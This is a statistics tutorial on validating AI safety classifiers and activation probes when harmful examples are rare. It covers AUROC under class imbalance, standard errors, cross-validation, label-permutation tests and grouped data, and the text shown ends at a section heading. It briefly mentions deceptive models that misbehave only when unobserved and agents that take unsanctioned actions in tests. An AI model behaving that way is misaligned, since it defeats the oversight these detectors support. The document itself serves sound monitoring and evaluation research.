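# Permutation-label tests and balanced subsampling for validating classifiers on highly imbalanced safety datasets

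## What a rare positive class does to a classifier's score

Permutation-label tests, balanced subsampling and repeated cross-validation are statistical checks on a classifier's performance. AI safety researchers use them when they have only a few dozen examples of a rare harmful behaviour on which to test a detector. A permutation-label test shuffles the labels and reruns the analysis to show what scores occur by chance. Balanced subsampling discards examples of the common class until both classes are the same size. Repeated cross-validation splits the data into training and test sets many times, with a different random seed each time. How much these checks prove depends on what else could have produced a high score, though people often offer the three together as proof that the score is real.

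### Safety classifiers and why their positives are rare

A safety classifier takes a piece of an AI system's activity (a prompt, a response, or a whole transcript) and returns a number that should be higher when the activity is harmful. An operator picks a threshold and acts on whatever scores above it. Some classifiers take text as input, and these may be large language models prompted with a description of what to look for, or smaller models trained for the job.

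Others, called probes, read the inside of the model under watch. A language model turns each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into a long vector of numbers at every layer, and these vectors are its activations. The simplest probe that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* is linear. It multiplies each token's activation vector x by a learned weight vector w and averages over the n tokens:

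score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a prompted language model. Google now uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

Both kinds of classifier learn from labelled examples, and harmful examples are scarce. Examples of the rare class are called positives, those of the common class are called negatives, and the share of positives is the prevalence, or base rate. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected answers from seven open-weight language models to about 6,000 prompts. Although roughly half of the prompts were labelled malicious, only 1,535 of the 41,944 prompt-response pairs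 (3.66%) were harmful. The rate for individual models ranged from 1.5% to 6.2%.

Finer-grained targets are rarer still. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) looked for the exact token at which a model starts to make something up. One test set had 265 such tokens among 10,985 (2.4%), and another had 57 among 11,914 (0.48%). Positives can be even rarer in ordinary traffic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in fewer than one in a thousand.

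Positive examples are rare partly because developers train models not to misbehave. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, add that a deceptive model may misbehave only rarely, or only when it expects to get away with it. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute report that the first versions of their test environments typically yielded no cases of the unsanctioned behaviour they wanted to study. They reworked the environments to draw it out, but many cells in their results still contained no cases. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced none in ten of the eleven environments, over 5,309 runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 123 cases in 9,844 runs in an environment where it reviewed security alerts.

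Labelling is the other bottleneck. If one response in several hundred is positive, somebody has to read several hundred to find it. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which looks for psychological risk factors in chatbot conversations, uses lightweight detectors to pick candidates and sends only those to a language-model judge. This cut the number of calls to the judge by about 97%. But nobody labelled a representative sample of the rest, so the true prevalence and the number of missed cases are unknown.

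All the arithmetic uses a made-up dataset of 2,000 AI agent transcripts. Reviewers have marked 40 as harmful and 1,960 as harmless, so the prevalence of harm is 2%. A team trains a probe on 4,096 activation values per transcript and wants to know whether the probe detects harm.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is close to useless when positives are rare. If 40 of 2,000 transcripts are harmful, a classifier that calls every transcript harmless is 98% accurate. A probe that catches 30 of the 40 harmful transcripts and raises 100 false alarms is only 94.5% accurate, yet most safety teams would be glad to have it. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes whether a language model is about to intervene in a conversation or stay silent, reports AUROC as its main probe metric for this reason.

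AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a plot of the share of positives above the threshold against the share of negatives above it, as the threshold moves from high to low. There is an equivalent definition that is easier to think with. Take every possible pair of one positive and one negative, and count how often the positive has the higher score. With n₁ positives and n₀ negatives,

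AUROC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (n₁ × n₀)

The running example has 40 × 1,960 = 78,400 pairs. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, random scores give about 0.5, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0. The always-harmless classifier gives all transcripts the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is exactly 0.5, despite its 98% accuracy.

### Prevalence drops out of the expected AUROC

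Class imbalance does not inflate the expected AUROC, although many people worry that a score of 0.9 overstates performance more with 2% positives than with 50%. AUROC is defined as the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half, and this probability does not depend on how common positives are.

Suppose the scorer is fixed, meaning that someone settled the rule for turning a transcript into a number before looking at these labels. Draw a positive at random and a negative at random. There is some probability p that the positive scores higher (ties counting half), and p depends on how the scorer treats harmful transcripts and how it treats harmless ones. How many there are of each doesn't enter. The AUROC is an average over n₁ × n₀ pairs, each with expected value p, and the expected value of an average of such terms is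 p whatever n₁ and n₀ are. (The pairs overlap and so are not independent, but expected values add up regardless.)

A small example shows how AUROC can stay the same when positives become rarer. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The positive scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Replacing each negative with ten copies lowers prevalence from 40% to about 6%, but the positive still scores higher in 50 of the 60 pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.83.

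McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove a version of this that ties it to false alarms. Set the threshold at the score of a randomly drawn positive and measure what share of the negatives lies above it. Then

AUROC = 1 − the expected value of that share

The share is computed within the negative class and the draw is made within the positive class, so prevalence does not appear in the formula. It does appear in McDermott and colleagues' corresponding formula for AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Many people recommend AUPRC as the better metric for rare classes. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers for the origin of that recommendation and found that authors often make it without a citation or credit it to papers that do not argue for it. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024)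 reach a compatible result in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. In their simulations and a real case from biology, the ROC curve is robust to imbalance and the precision-recall curve is highly sensitive to it.

When positives are rare, most of a classifier's alarms can be false even if its ranking is very good, because a small share of the negatives can still outnumber the true positives. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, simulates a rare positive class on which a classifier has an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision (an estimate of AUPRC) of only 0.32. Gupta and Buscaldi report a similar pair from real data, 0.900 and 0.330. The AUROC is accurate in such cases, but a reader who takes 0.95 to mean that most alarms will be correct is misreading it. Shrinking the negative class to the size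 of the positive one would not change what the AUROC estimates.

Tyagi and Heimersheim built test sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives to keep class imbalance from skewing their two metrics, AUROC and recall at a 1% false positive rate. Neither metric depends on the ratio of positives to negatives, so they didn't need to balance the sets for this reason. In the recall metric, the threshold is set so that 1% of the negatives score above it, and recall is the share of positives that score above that threshold.

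But the argument holds only if the scorer is fixed and the added negatives are of the same kind as the old ones. A probe retrained on a different mix of classes is a different scorer. If the team added 10,000 recipes and weather queries to its 1,960 transcripts, the AUROC would very likely go up, because recipes are easy to tell from cyberattacks. That gain would come from the kind of negatives added and would appear at any prevalence. I suspect a fair part of the folklore about inflated AUROCs comes from datasets that became more imbalanced and easier at the same time.

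### What rarity does do: it leaves few positives

A rare positive class increases the sampling error in a classifier's score. An AUROC computed from 40 positives can fall well above or below its expected value. Liu, Xie and Li likewise identify the variance of the estimate as the main concern in *Implications of imbalanced datasets for empirical ROC-AUC estimation in binary classification tasks*.

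For a useless scorer the size of the error has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Sort all N = n₁ + n₀ transcripts by score, give the lowest rank 1 and the highest rank N, and add up the ranks of the positives. Call the sum R. A positive's rank counts the transcripts below it plus itself, so if we take away the part that comes from positives outranking each other, what remains is the number of pairs the positives win:

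pairs won = R − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2

If the scores have no relation to the labels, the positives' ranks are a random draw of n₁ numbers from 1 to N without replacement. The variance of the sum of such a draw is n₁n₀(N + 1)/12. Dividing by (n₁n₀)², because AUROC is pairs won over all pairs, and taking the square root gives the standard error:

standard error = √[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀)]

For the running example, the standard error is √(2,001 / 940,800), or 0.046. The table also gives the standard error for other class sizes, and its last column shows 0.5 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

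| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | Where about 95% of useless scorers land |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 40 | 1,960 | 0.046 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.065 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 8 | 392 | 0.103 | 0.30 to 0.70 |

With 2,000 transcripts in total, the standard error is three and a half times as large with 40 positives as with an even split. The increase comes from the small number of positives. The row with 40 positives and 40 negatives is perfectly balanced, yet its error is larger than that of the row with 40 and 1,960. Extra negatives help a little, but with 40 positives, even an unlimited supply of negatives would leave the standard error at 0.0456. To halve it, the team needs about four times as many harmful transcripts.

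The formula holds when the scorer is fixed, no scores are tied, and the transcripts are independent. It describes the spread around 0.5 when there is no signal, so it does not give a confidence interval for a probe that works.

### Overfitting and cross-validation

The team fitted the probe in the example to the labels, and a fitted classifier can do very well on its training data without having learned anything about harm. This is overfitting, and it is severe when there are few positives and many features.

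A simple probe averages the positives, averages the negatives, and scores each transcript by its projection onto the difference. If its d features are pure noise, independent of each other and of the labels, with mean 0 and variance 1, each training positive still raises its own score by about d/n₁, where n₁ is the number of positives, because it is included in the positive average. The random part of the scores has a standard deviation of about √(d/n₁), so the training positives score roughly √(d/n₁) standard deviations above the negatives. With 40 positives, the training AUROC is about 0.76 for 40 features and 0.99 for 400. With all 4,096 activation values as features, the gap is about ten standard deviations and the training AUROC is 1.00. On new transcripts, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.5.

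Real activations are correlated, so their effective number is smaller than 4,096, but the problem still occurs in practice. In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly, with 200 questions per setting and tens of thousands of features. Several settings showed large gaps between training and test AUROC, so Vera interprets the probe results cautiously.

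The remedy is to score the probe only on held-out transcripts, which played no part in the fitting. Every step that learns from data must exclude these transcripts. Vera rescales the features with means and standard deviations from the training set alone, and keeps all versions of one question on the same side of the split.

If a dataset has 40 positives, a held-out fifth of the transcripts contains only 8 of them, and the test score has a standard error of 0.103 (from the table). A fixed scorer no better than chance would get above 0.65 on such a test about 7% of the time. Tyagi and Heimersheim work with as few as one to ten positives. Their main results use no separate validation set for tuning, because in the situation they simulate there would be too few examples to set any aside.

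K-fold cross-validation lets all 40 positives count towards the test result. With k = 5, the team divides the transcripts at random into five folds of 400, each with 8 positives and 392 negatives. It fits a probe on four folds (32 positives, 1,568 negatives), scores the fifth, and repeats this for each fold. Every transcript gets one score, from a probe trained without its label. The team can then compute one AUROC over all 2,000 held-out scores, or compute one per fold and average the five. Either result describes the training procedure, since the scores come from five slightly different probes. Because the five training sets overlap and each probe depends on the labels, the formula for a fixed scorer is only a rough guide to how much the AUROC would vary if there were no signal.

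### Where a high AUROC can come from

Suppose the cross-validated AUROC comes out at 0.80. There are five separate explanations for a number like that.

- Chance. The scores have nothing to do with harm, and the positives happened to land high. For a single fixed scorer on all 2,000 transcripts, 0.80 lies 6.5 standard errors above 0.5 and luck is not a serious candidate. On a single fold it lies 2.9 above, and if the team tried thirty layers and reported the best one, luck has had thirty attempts.
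- Overfitting. The probe has memorised its training examples, and some of them found their way into the score. Proper cross-validation removes this for the fitting itself, though not for choices the team made after seeing the results.
- A faulty pipeline. Information about the held-out labels leaks into the classifier, for example because copies of one transcript sit in two folds, or because someone used all 2,000 labels to select features before making the split.
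- A shortcut. The probe has learned something that goes with the label in this dataset and is not harm. In *Why2Speak* the examples of intervention came from reconstructed scenarios and many of the silent ones from ordinary dialogue, so a probe could succeed by telling the two sources apart. When the researchers compared examples within one family of scenarios, the signal before the model's reasoning fell close to what the text alone gave, while the signal after it stayed near the ceiling.
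- Real signal. The activations carry information about harm and the probe has found it.

These can also mix. A probe with enough real signal for 0.65, plus a leak worth another 0.15, reports 0.80 as well.

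## The label-permutation test, step by step

To run a label-permutation test, the team shuffles its 2,000 labels, so that 40 random transcripts are now labeled harmful, and reruns the analysis. The shuffle removes any real relationship between the activations and the labels, so the new probe can score well only by chance. After several hundred runs, the team knows which AUROCs occur by chance with this dataset and pipeline, and can check whether the real score is unusually high in comparison.

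### The null hypothesis

Write x for the features of a transcript (here its 4,096 activation values) and y for its label. Mukherjee, Golland and Panchenko (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, give the null hypothesis as

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y)

The null hypothesis is that features and labels are independent. If it is true, harmful and harmless transcripts have the same distribution of activations, and no classifier could tell them apart except by luck.

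If the null hypothesis is true and the transcripts are independent of each other, the labels are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them among transcripts leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Every arrangement of labels with the same class counts is then equally likely, including the real one. For example, suppose a fixed scorer gives six transcripts the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the two positives are the ones at 0.9 and 0.6. The positive has the higher score in 7 of the 8 positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. There are 15 ways to place two positive labels on six transcripts. Only the real arrangement and the one with the positives at 0.9 and 0.7 give an AUROC of at least 0.875. The p-value, the probability of doing at least this well by chance, is therefore 2/15, or about 0.13.

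That argument doesn't assume a normal distribution, a minimum sample size or classes of similar size. Shuffling the labels doesn't change how many there are of each, so every shuffled dataset has 40 positives and 1,960 negatives, like the real one. The test works even when accuracy is the metric. The always-harmless classifier is 98% accurate on the real labels and on every shuffle, so every shuffle ties with the real result and the p-value is 1.

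Very small datasets limit how low the p-value can go. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives an example with two groups of five, which allow 252 arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 1/252, or 0.004. With one positive among 50 transcripts, there are only 50 arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 0.02 even if that positive has the highest score. With 40 positives among 2,000, there are about 10⁸⁴ arrangements, so the team has to use a random sample of them.

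Exchangeability can fail when examples share a source. If ten of the harmful transcripts come from one attacker's session, they share a label and much of their content, but shuffling labels one at a time treats them as ten separate pieces of evidence. Mukherjee and colleagues add that the test assumes, but cannot verify, that the available examples represent the population adequately.

### The algorithm

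1. Run the full analysis on the real labels and record the AUROC.
2. Shuffle the labels at random over the transcripts, leaving the features where they are.
3. Rerun every step that uses the labels, and record the new AUROC.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled AUROCs.
5. Count the shuffled AUROCs that are at least as high as the real one. Call the count b, and compute

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

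Most mistakes happen in step 3. Besides fitting the probe, the steps that use labels include choosing the layer, selecting features, tuning the regularisation strength and weighting the classes. Assigning transcripts to folds also uses labels if the team balances the folds by label, so it has to balance them again after each shuffle. Otherwise, the real run will have exactly 8 positives in every fold while the shuffled runs have 5 in one and 12 in another. Extracting the activations doesn't use the labels, so the team does that once.

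Shuffling the labels only after selecting features can make pure noise look highly significant. Suppose all 4,096 features are independent noise, and the team uses all 2,000 labels to pick the 20 features that differ most between the classes before it cross-validates. The cross-validated AUROC will be a little over 0.9. If the team then shuffles the labels but keeps those 20 features, the shuffled runs score around 0.5 and the p-value is as small as it can be. If each run instead picks its own 20 features using the shuffled labels, the shuffled runs also score above 0.9, and the real result doesn't stand out from them.

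Refitting deals with overfitting in the same way. In *The Classification Permutation Test*, Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov (2016) point out that an overfitted classifier gets a misleadingly high score on both the real and the shuffled labels, so the comparison stays fair whatever classifier the researcher uses. They apply this to 1,003 people charged with drug felonies, whom a court had supposedly assigned to nine judges' calendars at random. If the assignment was random, the defendants' characteristics shouldn't predict it. A standard likelihood-ratio test on a logistic regression with 206 coefficients gave p = 0.007 for one of the calendars, apparently strong evidence against random assignment, but the same test raised a false alarm 36% of the time when Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov assigned defendants at random themselves. Their permutation test, which refits the regression after each shuffle,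 gave p = 0.241.

The permutation test remains valid if the team scores the probe on its own training data, but it can have no power. With thousands of noise features, the training AUROC is 1.00 on the real labels and on every shuffle, so p is 1 however much signal there is. With held-out scores, the test can detect the signal.

### Why the formula adds 1

The natural estimate of the p-value is b/B, the share of shuffles that do as well as the real labels. Phipson and Smyth show that it rejects true null hypotheses too often. If the null is true, the real AUROC is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in a ranking of itself and the B shuffled ones. So b takes each value from 0 to B with probability 1/(B + 1), and the probability that b/B is at or below a threshold α is

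(⌊αB⌋ + 1) / (B + 1)

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, this is 6/101, or 5.9%. At a threshold of 0.01 it is 2.0%, twice what it should be, and at 0.001 it is 1.0%, ten times what it should be. Adding 1 to both the count and the total brings the false-positive rate back to the threshold or just below it. The extra 1 stands for the real arrangement of labels, which is itself one of the arrangements that could have come up.

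The correction matters most when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 shuffles. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have b = 0 and a "p-value" of exactly zero, which remains significant after any correction for multiple testing. A team that tests a probe at every layer for every behaviour on a long list has the same problem.

Published work often omits the 1. Mukherjee and colleagues report p < 10⁻⁶ for telling tumours from normal tissue, but their 10,000 shuffles can't support a value below 1/10,001, about 0.0001. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov also leave the 1 out of their printed formula, and their inequality is reversed. It counts the shuffles that the real score equals or beats, so coding it as printed gives roughly 1 minus the p-value.

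### How many shuffles to run

The number of shuffles sets a floor under the p-value. With 100 shuffles the smallest possible result is 1/101, or 0.0099, even for a perfect probe. It also sets how much the result would change if the team ran the test again with fresh shuffles. The count b is a binomial draw, so the Monte Carlo error of the p-value is about

√[p(1 − p) / B]

| Shuffles | Smallest p-value | Monte Carlo error when p is 0.05 | Monte Carlo error when p is 0.01 |
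| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

A p-value that would settle at 0.05 with enough shuffles could easily come out as 0.03 or 0.07 with only 100, but with 10,000 it would come out between about 0.046 and 0.054.

The test remains valid despite Monte Carlo error. Phipson and Smyth note that the corrected p-value keeps its false-positive rate for any number of shuffles, and that running too few only reduces power, the chance of detecting a real signal. A test with 19 shuffles is valid at the 5% level, though the real AUROC has to beat all 19 to reach significance. But a team should decide on a larger number of shuffles at the start, rather than get a p-value of 0.06 from 100 shuffles and rerun the test with new seeds until it gets 0.04.

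The test usually takes little compute for a linear probe. A thousand shuffles with five-fold cross-validation require 5,000 fits, all on the same stored activations. A thousand refits are impractical for a classifier that takes a day to fine-tune, so many teams shuffle once instead.

One shuffled run is worth doing, but it isn't a test. With B = 1 the p-value can only be 1/2 or 1. Suppose the real AUROC is 0.62 and the single shuffled run gives 0.51. The team has learned that its pipeline doesn't produce high scores from random labels every time, which rules out some gross bugs. It hasn't learned how far shuffled scores spread, so it can't say whether 0.62 is unusual. For a fixed scorer on this dataset, 95% of useless results lie between 0.41 and 0.59, so a single shuffled run at 0.57 wouldn't be a sign of trouble either. Averaging many shuffled runs and reporting only the mean has the same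 fault, since the spread is the part that the team needs. (The mean itself isn't always 0.5, for reasons to do with how cross-validation splits the data.)

### Three different tests with the same name

Papers that report "a permutation test" may have shuffled the test labels, the training labels or both. These procedures answer different questions.

| Labels shuffled | Refit the probe? | Null hypothesis |
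| --- | --- | --- |
| Test labels only | No | The scores of this particular probe are unrelated to the test labels |
| All labels, before splitting the data | Yes | Features and labels are independent |
| Training labels only | Yes | Training on the real labels gives no better test score than training on random ones |

Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, compare shuffling only the test labels with shuffling all the labels. They split the data in half, train a classifier on one half and measure its accuracy on the other. Shuffling only the test labels shows whether this one classifier differs from chance. Shuffling all the labels and training a new classifier each time shows, they say, whether anyone could learn a classifier that differs from chance. They prefer the full shuffle because the test statistic comes from the whole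 procedure, so each permutation should repeat all of it. They give no formal proof for this preference, and they expect the difference to be negligible in large samples.

Shuffling only the test labels is the right choice if the team has a finished probe, intends to deploy it, and has a separate test set. It needs no refitting and takes seconds. For AUROC, the shuffling is hardly necessary, because the standard error for a fixed scorer already describes this null distribution. That standard error is 0.103 for a test set with 8 positives and 392 negatives. The method doesn't suit cross-validation, because each held-out score comes from a probe trained on the other folds' labels, so the 2,000 scores already depend on the labels the team would be shuffling.

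The full shuffle reruns the whole pipeline, including cross-validation, on shuffled labels. Golland and Fischl (2003), in a paper also called *Permutation Tests for Classification*, used it on brain scans. In each of 10,000 permutations, they drew a set of training and test cases, relabelled them all at random while keeping the classes equal in size, and repeated 1,000 rounds of cross-validation on the relabelled data.

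Ramdas and colleagues' phrase about whether anyone could learn a classifier slightly overstates what the test shows. A small p-value is evidence against independence, but a large one means only that this training procedure, with this amount of data, didn't find a relationship. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov simulated two groups of 100 in which each of three variables had the same distribution in both groups and only the correlations between the variables differed. Logistic regression on the three variables couldn't distinguish the groups, but a random forest could, and so could logistic regression with products of pairs of variables. A linear probe would miss this kind of difference in a model's activations, and its permutation test would be non-significant however many shuffles the team ran.

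A classifier-based test can miss a weak signal even when the classifier suits the data. Ramdas and colleagues calculated the power of such a test for two normally distributed classes of equal size with a known covariance, using half the data for training. Its power improves with sample size at the same rate as the best possible test's, but with a worse constant. Setting their two power formulas equal shows that, when the signal is weak, the classifier-based test needs √(2π), or about 2.5, times as many examples to reach the same power.

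### When shuffling only the training labels misleads

Some studies keep the test labels fixed. In *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022) set aside 147 young people as a final test set. To get a null distribution, they shuffled the training labels 1,000 times, reran the whole pipeline each time, and scored each model on the true test labels. This seems natural, since a model trained on random labels should learn nothing about the true ones.

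If features and labels are independent, this version is as valid as the full shuffle, so a small p-value from it is evidence against independence. But when there is a real signal, the two classes still differ in the test set because its labels aren't shuffled, and a probe trained on shuffled labels can align with that difference by chance.

In the extreme case, a single direction in the activations has nearly all the variance, and harmful transcripts lie further along it than harmless ones. Any probe the team fits will then measure position along that direction, and the training labels determine only which end counts as harmful. Suppose training on the real labels gives the correct end and an AUROC of 0.95. Training on shuffled labels gives the correct end half the time, so half of the shuffled runs have an AUROC of 0.95 and the other half have 0.05. The real result ties with about half of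 the shuffled ones, so the p-value is about 0.5 even though the probe is excellent. A full shuffle would also scramble the test labels, so the shuffled AUROCs would cluster around 0.5, far below 0.95.

The null distribution can widen even when one direction is much less dominant. Suppose a probe scores transcripts by the difference between the average positive and the average negative. Suppose also that one direction has 64 times the variance of each of the other 4,095, which is only 1.5% of the total, and that harm shows up in that direction alone, with an AUROC of 0.95. About half of the probes trained on shuffled labels would have an AUROC above 0.82 or below 0.18. The real probe would still outperform nearly all of them, but a team that tried a single training-label shuffle and got 0.85 could waste a week looking for a leak that doesn't exist.

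Readers can't always tell from a paper which labels were shuffled. Mukherjee and colleagues print an algorithm that shuffles the labels of the whole dataset, but for one of their experiments they mention only permuting the training labels before training. A methods section needs to specify which labels the researchers shuffled and whether they refitted the model.

### Significance and effect size

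That experiment also shows most clearly what a p-value leaves out. Mukherjee and colleagues had brain scans of 50 people with Alzheimer-type dementia and 50 healthy people of similar age, with more than 300,000 cortical thickness measurements per person. They trained a linear classifier on 50 cases and tested it on 10, 20 or 40 others, averaging over 1,000 random splits and using 10,000 permutations.

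| Test cases | Error rate | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

The classifier is wrong about 29% of the time in every row, and only the number of test cases changes. The null distribution narrows as test cases are added, so a classifier trained on random labels is less likely to get 71% right on 40 people than on 10. Golland and Fischl report the same pattern for these scans with 40 training cases. Their p-values were 0.17, 0.05 and 0.007, with error rates of 0.29 to 0.30.

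Adding training data can raise the p-value if it leaves too few test cases. When Mukherjee and colleagues tested on everyone left over from training, the p-value fell to 0.02 at 50 training cases and then rose again, because each additional training case left one fewer to test on. They advise keeping at least 10 test examples in each round of cross-validation. A team with 40 positives is mainly short of positive test examples. Ten-fold cross-validation leaves only 4 in each fold, although pooling the folds lets the test use all 40.

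When classifiers are tested on different datasets, the one with the higher error rate can have the lower p-value. Mukherjee and colleagues used one person's brain activity to tell whether that person was looking at a face or a house, with an error rate of 8% and p = 0.01 from 30 recordings. One of their classifiers for telling tumours from normal tissue had an error rate of 30% but p = 0.008, because there were 280 tissue samples. They conclude that a reader needs both the error rate and the p-value, since a low p-value can come from well-separated classes with few examples or from overlapping classes with many. They also warn that statistical significance doesn't guarantee that the observed error rate is close to the true one.

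A significant label test also does not show what the classifier relies on. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) pairs it with a second test that keeps the labels fixed and permutes the features within each class. In the running example, the team would shuffle each activation feature separately, first among the 40 harmful transcripts and then among the 1,960 harmless ones. Each class keeps the same values of every feature, so any difference between the class averages remains, but the shuffle destroys the way features vary together within a class. If the classifier does clearly better on the real data than on these permuted versions, it must be using dependencies between features.

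A flexible classifier might make no errors on either of two datasets, each with two features. In the first, both features are high in harmful transcripts and low in harmless ones. The classifier still makes no errors after the features are permuted within classes. In the second, the two features are both high or both low in harmful transcripts, while harmless transcripts have one high and one low. Neither feature predicts the label alone, so permuting within classes reduces the classifier's accuracy to chance. Given enough transcripts, the label test returns its smallest possible p-value for both datasets. Its null hypothesis is that features and labels are independent, and almost any relationship between them makes this false, including a shortcut such as transcript length.

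With enough data, even a very weak relationship becomes significant. For a fixed scorer and the running example's 40 positives and 1,960 negatives, an AUROC of 0.576 gives p = 0.05. With ten times as many of each, an AUROC of 0.524 is enough, though nobody would deploy a detector that weak.

Suppose the team's cross-validated AUROC is 0.62. If the probe were a fixed scorer, that would be 2.6 standard errors above 0.5, and about 5 in 1,000 useless scorers would do as well. The team runs 1,000 full shuffles, and 5 of them reach 0.62. The p-value is 6/1,001, or 0.006, with a Monte Carlo error of about 0.002. If the AUROC were 0.95, which is 9.8 standard errors above 0.5, no shuffle would come close, and the p-value would be 1/1,001, or 0.001. That is the smallest p-value that 1,000 shuffles can give, and with 10,000 shuffles it would be 0.0001. With only 100 shuffles, there is about a six in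 ten chance that none would reach 0.62, in which case an AUROC of 0.62 and one of 0.95 would both get a p-value of 0.0099.

The two probes perform very differently in use. If the scores within each class follow normal curves of equal width, and each probe's threshold is set so that 1% of harmless transcripts (about 20) are falsely flagged, the probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about 20 of the 40 harmful transcripts. The probe with an AUROC of 0.62 catches about one.

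## Shuffling labels when examples are related

Shuffling labels individually is valid only if the labels are exchangeable. Many safety datasets break this condition because developers build the examples from a much smaller number of prompts, scenarios or sessions.

Examples may be related because several responses answer the same prompt. Mishra and colleagues' dataset has about seven responses per prompt, one from each model. Several prompts may also be variations on one scenario. Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, trained probes on 144 prompts, eight for each of 18 scenarios. If a team labels the individual steps of an agent's transcript, neighbouring steps share most of their context, and harmful steps tend to come in runs. Researchers also write pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that differ by a few words. Examples in the same group have similar activations.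 Their labels are also related, since all responses to one prompt have the same label and the two requests in a pair have opposite labels by design.

### Forty harmful transcripts from eight prompts

Suppose the team finds that its 2,000 transcripts are five responses to each of 400 prompts, and that the 40 harmful ones are all the responses to just 8 prompts. Suppose also that the probe's score depends only on the prompt. The 40 positives then carry no more information than 8 would. Comparing transcripts instead of prompts counts every pair of prompts 25 times, which leaves the AUROC unchanged.

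If the probe is a fixed scorer with no signal, the standard error of its AUROC is 0.103, the value for 8 positives and 392 negatives. A free shuffle, which moves each label separately, scatters the 40 harmful labels over about 38 different prompts. The shuffled AUROCs have a standard error of only 0.046, so the null distribution is too narrow and the p-value too small. The free shuffle gives an AUROC of 0.62 a p-value of 0.005, but the correct value is about 0.12.

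Responses to one prompt usually get similar scores rather than identical ones. If the ranks of two responses to the same prompt have correlation ρ, and each prompt has m responses, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With five responses per prompt, even a modest correlation matters. The last column shows how often a useless probe would appear significant at the 5% level if the labels were shuffled freely.

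| Correlation ρ | Correct standard error | Correct p-value for an AUROC of 0.62 | False positives of the free shuffle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.046 | 0.005 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.062 | 0.03 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.07 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.103 | 0.12 | 23% |

Running more shuffles doesn't help. It only estimates the wrong null distribution more precisely.

### Four restricted permutations

A restricted permutation either shuffles labels only within groups or moves each group's labels as a unit. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls the corresponding assumptions within-block and whole-block exchangeability. The right choice depends on how the labels could have come out differently. In the table, 1 is a harmful example, 0 is a harmless one, and brackets enclose a group.

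| Shuffle | Labels before | Labels after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole groups | (1 1) (0 0) (0 0) | (0 0) (0 0) (1 1) |
| Within groups | (1 0 0) (1 1 0) | (0 0 1) (1 0 1) |
| Within pairs | (1 0) (1 0) (1 0) | (0 1) (1 0) (0 1) |
| Circular shift of a series | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 |

Each shuffle tests a different null hypothesis and allows a different number of distinct arrangements, counting the real one.

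| Shuffle | Null hypothesis | Number of arrangements | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole groups | Whether a prompt is harmful is unrelated to the activations of its responses | Ways to choose the harmful prompts | 8 of 16 prompts: 12,870 |
| Within groups | Among responses to the same prompt, harm is unrelated to activations | Ways to place the labels in each group, multiplied together | 8 prompts, each with 2 harmful responses out of 5: 10⁸ |
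| Within pairs | Which member of a pair is harmful is unrelated to activations | 2 to the power of the number of pairs | 40 pairs: about 10¹² |
| Circular shift | When harm occurs is unrelated to how the activations change over time | Length of the series, multiplied across series | One series of 200 steps: 200 |

### Shuffling whole groups

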